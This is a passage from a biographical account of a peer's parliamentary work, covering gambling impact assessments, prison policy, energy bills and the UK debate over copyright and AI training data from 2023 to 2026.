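Foster said that the most deprived council areas had three times as many gambling premises per head as the least deprived. Councils that tried to refuse new ones faced the companies' lawyers and always lost. He said that Brent Council in London, which led a group of councils on the issue, had complained that it was easier to stop a fast-food shop opening beside a school than a "high street casino" beside a homeless shelter.

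His evidence was stronger on where the premises were than on whether they caused harm. Companies choose places where they expect customers, so a poor area with many gambling premises might have had high levels of harm anyway. The growth was also uneven, as the number of adult gaming centres (arcades of slot machines) rose by 7% between 2022 and 2024 while betting shops continued to close.

He would have preferred to delete "aim to permit", but neither Conservative nor Labour ministers would agree. He therefore borrowed the cumulative impact assessment from alcohol licensing. A council gathers and publishes evidence that an area already has too many pubs or bars, and can then use it to refuse more. The Conservatives had promised the same for gambling in their 2023 White Paper, and Labour repeated the promise, but both would act only "when parliamentary time allows". Foster began attaching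 the idea to bills already before Parliament.

| Date | Proposed by | Who makes the assessment | Decisions affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Foster | Planning authority | Planning permission | Minister refused |
| October 2025 | Foster | Licensing authority | Planning permission | Defeated |
| March 2026 | Foster | Licensing authority | Planning permission and licences | Withdrawn for talks |
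| April 2026 | Government | Licensing authority | Licences | Became law |

A new gambling business needs both planning permission and a licence, which a council usually handles separately. Foster's first amendment gave the assessment to the planning authority because he was amending the Planning and Infrastructure Bill. The minister replied that the licensing authority was the right body. On 29 October Foster proposed a version in which the licensing authority would make the assessment and the planning authority would normally have to refuse permission on the basis of that assessment.

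Baroness Taylor of Stevenage, the minister in the October debate, refused this version too. She said that the two sides of a council might come into conflict, and that the amendment gave the licensing authority no way to use its own assessment in licensing decisions. Foster insisted that he had copied the alcohol system exactly, but the minister was right about the assessments, which do guide licensing decisions in that system. Her objection was to the drafting, but she also turned down his offer to withdraw the amendment in return for a meeting before the bill's final stage.

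Foster then forced a vote and lost by 97 to 128. According to UK Parliament's *Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (2025), his support came from 51 Liberal Democrats, 29 independent crossbenchers, nine Conservatives and eight others. No Conservative voted against him, but most did not vote, even though the amendment reflected their party's former policy. Another 32 Conservative votes would have carried it. Lord Jamieson, the Conservative spokesman, said only that his party would hold the government to account.

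Foster tried again on 5 March 2026 with an amendment to the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill, apologising for being "a one-trick pony". This version covered licences as well as planning. Parallel Parliament's *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill* records that Taylor still would not accept it but promised to work with him, and that Foster withdrew it. The government tabled its own version 13 days later, called a "gambling impact assessment".

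Peers debated the amendment on 13 April. Taylor thanked Foster for his detailed work, and Foster quoted his 2004 speech calling for "strong and absolute powers" for councils over casinos. He had a slight concern about the amendment's wording, but Taylor had assured him by letter that it would strengthen councils' position. "I hope she is right," he said, according to Parallel Parliament's *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill Debate*. Jamieson supported the amendment but thought it longer and less clear than Foster's, and feared it would lead to expensive appeals. The bill became law on 29 April.

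The power took effect on 27 November 2026 in England, Wales and Scotland, but councils don't have to use it. A council that does must first consult the police, gambling businesses and representatives of those likely to be affected. It then publishes evidence that more licences in a particular area would probably conflict with the licensing objectives. It may set a cap, so that the assessment applies only when the number of licences exceeds it. The council can then adopt a policy of refusing new bingo halls, betting shops, adult gaming centres and family entertainment centres there.

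An applicant can still succeed by showing that its own premises would be reasonably consistent with the objectives. The policy does not affect existing licences, though it can affect requests to change or transfer one, according to *Gambling Impact Assessments Now In Force In Britain* (2026). Casinos are exempt because other rules already restrict their number and location.

Foster's amendments would also have let councils act where more premises would be "harmful to the wellbeing of the community". The government left this out of the Act, so a council worried about a declining high street must still link that worry to crime, unfair gambling or harm to vulnerable people. In its announcement, *English Devolution Bill receives Royal Assent*, the government promised that councils could "prevent new gambling shops opening". Taylor was more careful, telling peers that the measure was "in no way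 a blanket ban".

The barrister Gerald Gouriet argued in *Gambling Impact Assessments* that the change had reversed the old presumption, so that a council with an assessment could now in effect aim to refuse applications. He called some of the drafting "raw" and complained that ministers had slipped a major reform into an unrelated bill at a late stage. The complaint about drafting is fair, and neither house changed a word of the proposal. But the policy was already public through a White Paper, several ministerial promises and Foster's three attempts to make it law.

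Planning appeals remain a weakness. Foster quoted an Observer report that councils had refused 85 planning applications of this kind between 2021 and 2025, and the Planning Inspectorate had overturned 59 of the refusals. He partly blamed the "aim to permit" rule, although it governs licences. An impact assessment does not bind a planning inspector, but a company that wins its appeal will still need a licence, which the council may now have grounds to refuse.

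"Aim to permit" itself may soon be repealed. MPs debated a motion calling for its removal in January 2026, and in August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to repeal it and to require planning permission for adult gaming centres in England. Evans (2026), in *Burnham to scrap 'aim to permit' for UK betting shops*, reported that Burnham called betting shops and vape shops "dodgy businesses". Brent Council claimed some of the credit in *Prime Minister commits to gambling shop reforms following campaign by Brent* (2026). Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Minister Says the Aim to Permit Consultation Will Start Very Shortly*, reported that in October the gambling minister, Vicky Foxcroft, said a consultation would start very shortly but gave no date. At the end of November the regulator was still waiting for the consultation.

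Foster probably changed when impact assessments were introduced, though he did not invent them and both main parties had already promised them. Ministers had been waiting for a suitable bill, and he kept offering them one until they used it.

### Prisons and sentencing

Foster became chair of the Justice and Home Affairs Committee in early 2024, when he left the Communications and Digital Committee. UK Parliament still listed him as chair in March 2026, and the usual three-year term would end in about January 2027.

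Under his chairmanship the committee published *Better prisons: less crime* in July 2025, after hearing from people who run, inspect and work in prisons. The report was mainly about leadership and staffing. The committee argued that prisons should concentrate on preventing reoffending, and that overcrowding, drugs, inexperienced staff and long hours without activity made this much harder. It wanted more control for governors over their prisons, better recruitment and training for officers, and more education and work for prisoners.

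In October 2025 the prisons minister told Foster that they both wanted prisons to be places where people turned their lives around. The education budget had risen by 3%, but the minister admitted that higher costs would mean many prisons provided less education. Only five of more than 100 prisons were offering 31 hours a week of work or other useful activity.

Foster opened a debate on the report on 12 February 2026, nearly seven months after it came out. Five new peers chose the debate for their first speeches. He had made a related argument about the Sentencing Bill, which aimed to replace many short prison terms with community sentences. He supported the change because he thought community sentences prevented reoffending better, but he doubted that the government would provide the means to carry them out. In September 2026 ministers said that converting laundries, offices and storerooms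 would create between 200 and 900 cells. Foster thought they seemed to be "plucking figures out of the air".

He also used the Sentencing Bill to raise the issue of gambling among offenders. His amendments in January 2026 dealt with the different treatment of gambling disorder and addiction to drugs or alcohol. They did not change the law, but on 21 January Lord Timpson, the prisons minister, wrote to thank him for raising the subject. In the letter, *Gambling Harms in the CJS*, Timpson (2026) promised to improve how staff identify gambling problems, including through a new tool for assessing offenders' risks and needs.

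Timpson wanted weekly Gamblers Anonymous meetings in every prison. Earlier that month he had told peers that the organisation was active in 11 prisons, but he corrected this to at least seven, with two more making other arrangements. The department had lacked accurate figures on the help available, and Timpson said that officials were working to make the reporting more reliable. He promised Foster a progress report before the summer recess.

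### Energy and electrical safety

Foster has introduced four bills of his own in the Lords, three of them about saving energy. The energy bill that got furthest would have required ministers to ensure that homes reached band C on the energy performance scale. Peers debated its principle in February 2020, but it did not progress after that.

He also pressed ministers on a gap between two climate targets. Under the Paris Agreement, Britain had promised to cut its emissions to around 260 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2030. Its legally binding carbon budget for 2028 to 2032 allowed an average of about 345 million tonnes a year. In a series of written questions from November 2024, Foster asked whether the government would make the tougher target binding. Ministers said this was unnecessary because carbon budgets were already law, though they accepted that Britain would have to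 emit less than the budget allowed to meet the 2030 promise. They projected emissions of 327 million tonnes for that year, before counting policies still in development.

His fourth bill came closest to becoming law. It would have required home sellers, in specified circumstances, to give prospective buyers an electrical safety certificate. Private landlords in England already had to have their wiring checked at least every five years, but people buying a home had no similar protection. The bill completed its stages in the Lords on 1 February 2023, but lapsed because the Commons had not passed it when the parliamentary session ended that October.

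## Large language models, copyright and AI transparency, 2023–2026

A large language model is an AI system that produces and analyses text. Such models underpin ChatGPT and similar tools, as Computer Weekly explains. Developers train them on very large amounts of writing, from which they learn the patterns in language that they use to produce text. Programs called crawlers copy much of this writing from web pages, and copyright protects a good deal of it.

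In the UK, anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. The UK already had an exception for text and data mining, which means copying works for computer analysis, but it covered only non-commercial research. AI companies wanted another that covered commercial training. Under a rights reservation system, or opt-out, developers may use a work unless its owner has said no. Website owners can already opt out by using a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away.

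### The 2023 inquiry

Foster had addressed copyright in the debates on the Digital Economy Act 2010. He returned to it when the Communications and Digital Committee began an inquiry into large language models in July 2023, and he opened the questioning at the inquiry's copyright hearing on 7 November. Google had told the committee that it always sought to comply with intellectual property law when training models, and Amazon and Meta had said much the same. Foster asked what the companies meant by compliance and whether they should be paying, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

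Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, replied that the companies were breaking the law on a massive scale. He cited Books3, a collection of 120,000 pirated books that he said developers had used for training. Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright scholar at Brunel University London, also thought developers needed licences, though she confirmed to Foster that some of them read the law differently. Foster then asked how the companies could claim to comply. Richard Mollet of RELX, which publishes research and builds AI tools, suggested they had American law in mind. Some people argue that "fair use", the broad American defence Foster had opposed in 2011, covers training.

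Foster's last question that day, which he called "noddy", was which country's law applied at each stage if a company built a model in the United States and someone adapted it in Britain. Bosher said that copyright owners could generally sue where the harm occurred. Foster then asked whether Lord Hall, another member of the committee, would have to sue in every country if an American model were trained on a book of his that sold all over the world. The chair asked Bosher to reply in writing.

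No one at that hearing argued that commercial training was lawful without a licence. Three weeks earlier, however, Jeremy Silver, who ran Digital Catapult, a publicly funded body that helps companies adopt new technology, had told the Communications and Digital Committee that training a model did not, technically at least, make a copy. He thought the spirit of copyright law protected creators but its current wording did not, so Parliament would have to change it. Foster was present but did not ask him any questions.

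Meta and Microsoft appeared before the Communications and Digital Committee on 14 November. Foster argued that anyone who used protected text to build a commercial product clearly needed a licence, because "the focus is on intent". This slightly misstated the law. Copying without permission can infringe copyright whether or not anyone profits, and the commercial purpose matters mainly because it rules out the research exception. But his conclusion would still hold if training involves copying.

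Foster asked Rob Sherman of Meta whether the company was confident that it had used no copyrightable data. Both men had said they were not experts on copyright, and Sherman replied that he was the wrong person to ask. He was wary of making developers negotiate with individual copyright owners or pay for content that had no economic value to them, and he expected the courts to take a decade or more to settle the law.

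Owen Larter of Microsoft mentioned the company's promise to take on the legal risk if customers' use of its AI assistants led to copyright claims. Foster welcomed the promise but pointed out that it concerned what a model produced, while he was asking how companies built it. He asked twice whether creators should be paid, however difficult it was to arrange, and Larter never answered yes or no.

Larter argued for a copyright exception, saying that models needed large and varied datasets to work well and avoid bias, and that only the biggest companies would be able to train them if data became too hard to obtain. The EU and Japan had exceptions that covered AI training. Larter supported introducing one in Britain, as recommended by a review led by Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser. Vallance later became the minister who answered Foster's questions on the subject.

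A week later, developers also made a practical argument to the Communications and Digital Committee. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind said that crawlers could not check copyright automatically because no register recorded the status of everything on the web, and that developers could not fully remove a work's effect from a finished model. He and Jonas Andrulis of the German company Aleph Alpha favoured opt-outs. Andrulis said that a company with every right to use people's messages might still end up with part of *Harry Potter* if someone had sent a friend a passage from it. He said that letting owners search for their works and demand their removal would be a massive hindrance, especially for small developers.

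These are good reasons to doubt that developers could negotiate separately with every author, but weaker reasons for not paying anyone, since organisations can sell licences on behalf of many creators at once. Conway had proposed this, although he admitted that no such licence for AI training was yet on the market.

On 28 November Foster asked Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister for AI, whether developers should pay for their training data. Camrose told the Communications and Digital Committee that copying a protected work without permission or an exception was generally an infringement, but that the answer might vary between models. He wanted developers and rights holders to reach a voluntary agreement. Foster also asked whether there would be a benefit in making developers disclose their data, whether or not they had to pay for it, since a model's safety and usefulness depended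 on the quality of that data. Camrose accepted the premise but wanted to test voluntary standards before deciding on a law.

At a hearing on AI safety on 8 November, Foster asked whether developers could learn from industries such as aviation, and whether Britain should write its own rules or wait for an international agreement. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, told the Communications and Digital Committee that Britain should go ahead because international bodies moved slowly. He recommended the "safety case", a reasoned argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Foster worried about a "chicken and egg" problem, in which regulators with only simple tests would write simplistic rules. He also wanted to ask who would be liable for models developed abroad, but postponed the question.

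Foster left the committee on 31 January 2024, and the committee published its report two days later. According to Computer Weekly, it told the government not to "sit on its hands" while developers exploited other people's work. It also wanted ministers to weigh the benefits and risks of open models, which allow more access and competition but are harder to control. The report's conclusion on copyright is consistent with Foster's questions, but several other members had pressed witnesses on the same points. The Lords debated the report that November (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

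### The case against an opt-out

On 17 December 2024 the new Labour government published a consultation on copyright and AI. Its preferred option was an exception to copyright for text and data mining, including commercial AI training, with an opt-out for owners. On 28 January 2025 peers defied the government by passing amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill from Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer, which Foster had supported. Foster also obtained a short debate on the copyright proposal, held on 30 January and reported in Hansard's *Creative Industries* (2025).

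Foster began by claiming that AI companies had committed "theft on a grand scale". He wondered how American developers had the gall to complain that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had used their models to train its own. He denied setting copyright against AI, since creative businesses had been early users of the technology.

He then argued that AI companies would themselves suffer if they did not pay creators, many of whom already earned little. If creators earned even less, they would stop producing the high-quality work that developers needed. Lord Black, deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, cited a forecast that between 2026 and 2032 developers would use up the stock of public text written by people. He added that models would then get worse by training on their own output.

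This part of the case is plausible but hard to prove. Lord Freyberg said in the same debate that visual artists' median income had fallen by 47% since 2010, to £12,500. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, and many artists kept working through them. Artists who earn this little may be close to giving up, or they may be willing to make art for almost nothing. The effect of licensing would depend on how much of the money reached them.

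Foster was also "unconvinced by arguments of legal uncertainty". He thought the government should update existing law to improve transparency and enforcement, and help creators to enforce it instead of casting doubt on it. Camrose, now speaking for the Conservative opposition, agreed that theft was wrong but said that to enforce copyright, an owner had to know that a developer had used a work and in which country. Foster had himself raised the problem of identifying the country in 2023, and he did not solve it in this speech.

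Finally, he argued that the opt-out was unproven and would burden the people least able to cope with it, such as independent artists and small music labels, who could spend hundreds of hours on paperwork. If ministers introduced it in stages, some kinds of work might have less protection than others. Freyberg gave the example of a museum visitor who photographs an opted-out painting and posts it on a social media site that allows AI training. The painting could then be used for training despite the artist's refusal.

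Black and Lord Clement-Jones went too far in saying that no working opt-out system existed anywhere in the world. Mollet had told Foster's committee in 2023 that the EU's opt-out worked "tolerably well", though it was still early days. He added that it was easier to protect everything on a publisher's own site than individual works scattered across the internet, which supports Foster's concern about small creators. An opt-out also conflicted with the position Foster had taken on the licensing exchange in 2011, since creators who did nothing would lose some of their protection.

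### Disclosure and payment

Foster wanted developers to disclose the individual works they had used. He said that they could not otherwise prove they had respected an opt-out. He also wanted them to identify their crawlers and give an assurance that these would recognise and obey owners' notices. Disclosing the crawlers would be much easier than disclosing the works, given the problems that Ghahramani and Andrulis had described. Mollet answered such objections by saying that a developer who did not know what was in a system was hardly responsible.

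Foster did not think disclosure would be enough to get creators paid. It would give them evidence, but they would still have to go to court, which few could afford. He asked what else the government had in mind but did not propose an alternative.

Vallance, by then a peer and science minister, said the aim was "quite the opposite of theft". He said creators, especially new and solo artists, already struggled to control or earn money from their work, and the government wanted to give them more control while giving developers lawful access to good material. He promised not to proceed unless the system was simple, effective and accessible. He was less forthcoming on Foster's more specific questions.

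| Foster's question | Vallance's reply |
|---|---|
| Do suitable opt-out tools exist? | Some do, but they need to be better and simpler |
| Have developers promised to buy licences? | No answer |
| Will owners have a formal role in approving the system? | It must work for creators, but no formal role offered |
| Must developers list individual works? | Transparency is fundamental, but must not overburden small businesses |
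| How will creators get paid without going to court? | Through an easy payment mechanism, with no details |
| Can developers rely on the exception for temporary copies? | The consultation asks about this |

Foster had said that the government had made little or no assessment of the effect on creators. Vallance pointed to a 22-page assessment of the options, which an independent committee had rated green, but admitted that it contained no detailed economic data. Foster was wrong to suggest that there might be no assessment, but right that ministers did not yet know what their preferred option would cost creators.

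On 10 February he asked Vallance to rule out any opt-out that lacked the "full support of rights holders". Vallance replied that he could not promise this because they might not all have the same views (Hansard, 2025). This was a fair answer, since RELX, for example, both owned copyright and developed AI, and its interests were unlikely to match those of a freelance illustrator. Requiring full support would have let a single objector block any system, so Foster's earlier request for a formal role was more realistic.

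In May Foster quoted a new report from the US Copyright Office, which warned that AI training could seriously harm the market for creative works and said that an opt-out was inconsistent with the principle of consent. He asked the minister, Baroness Twycross, whether she would at least listen to "our US partners". "I am listening; I just do not agree," she replied, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She said the government was still considering more than 11,500 responses to its consultation, mostly from creators. Foster's quotations were more one-sided than the US report, which also concluded that fair use would cover some AI training.

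### The Data (Use and Access) Act and the 2026 reports

Kidron's January amendments would have made developers who served British customers follow UK copyright law wherever they trained their models. Developers would also have had to disclose their crawlers and the works they had used, much as Foster wanted. MPs removed the amendments. Peers sent back several narrower versions, mainly about transparency, before giving way in June 2025.

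The Data (Use and Access) Act became law that month without changing the copyright rules for AI training. It required the government to publish, within nine months, an economic assessment of its options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI. The assessment was close to what Foster had asked for in January, but he did not get the disclosure rules.

Getty Images' London lawsuit against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, then showed a weakness in his argument that existing law was sufficient. Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's photographs. A British creator with a good claim in principle could thus have no way to pursue it in the UK if the developer had trained its model abroad.

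The Communications and Digital Committee returned to the subject in a report of March 2026, two years after Foster left, and favoured licensing over a new exception. In its own report the same month, the government said it no longer preferred the opt-out, but it did not choose a replacement. Foster had helped make the case against the opt-out, alongside Kidron, Clement-Jones and a large campaign by musicians, writers and publishers.

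### AI in prisons

Foster was more supportive of AI as a tool for public services. In November 2025 he welcomed its use to help prevent prisoners from being released by mistake. Prisons in England and Wales had mistakenly released 262 people in the year to March 2025, and some later cases caused a public outcry.
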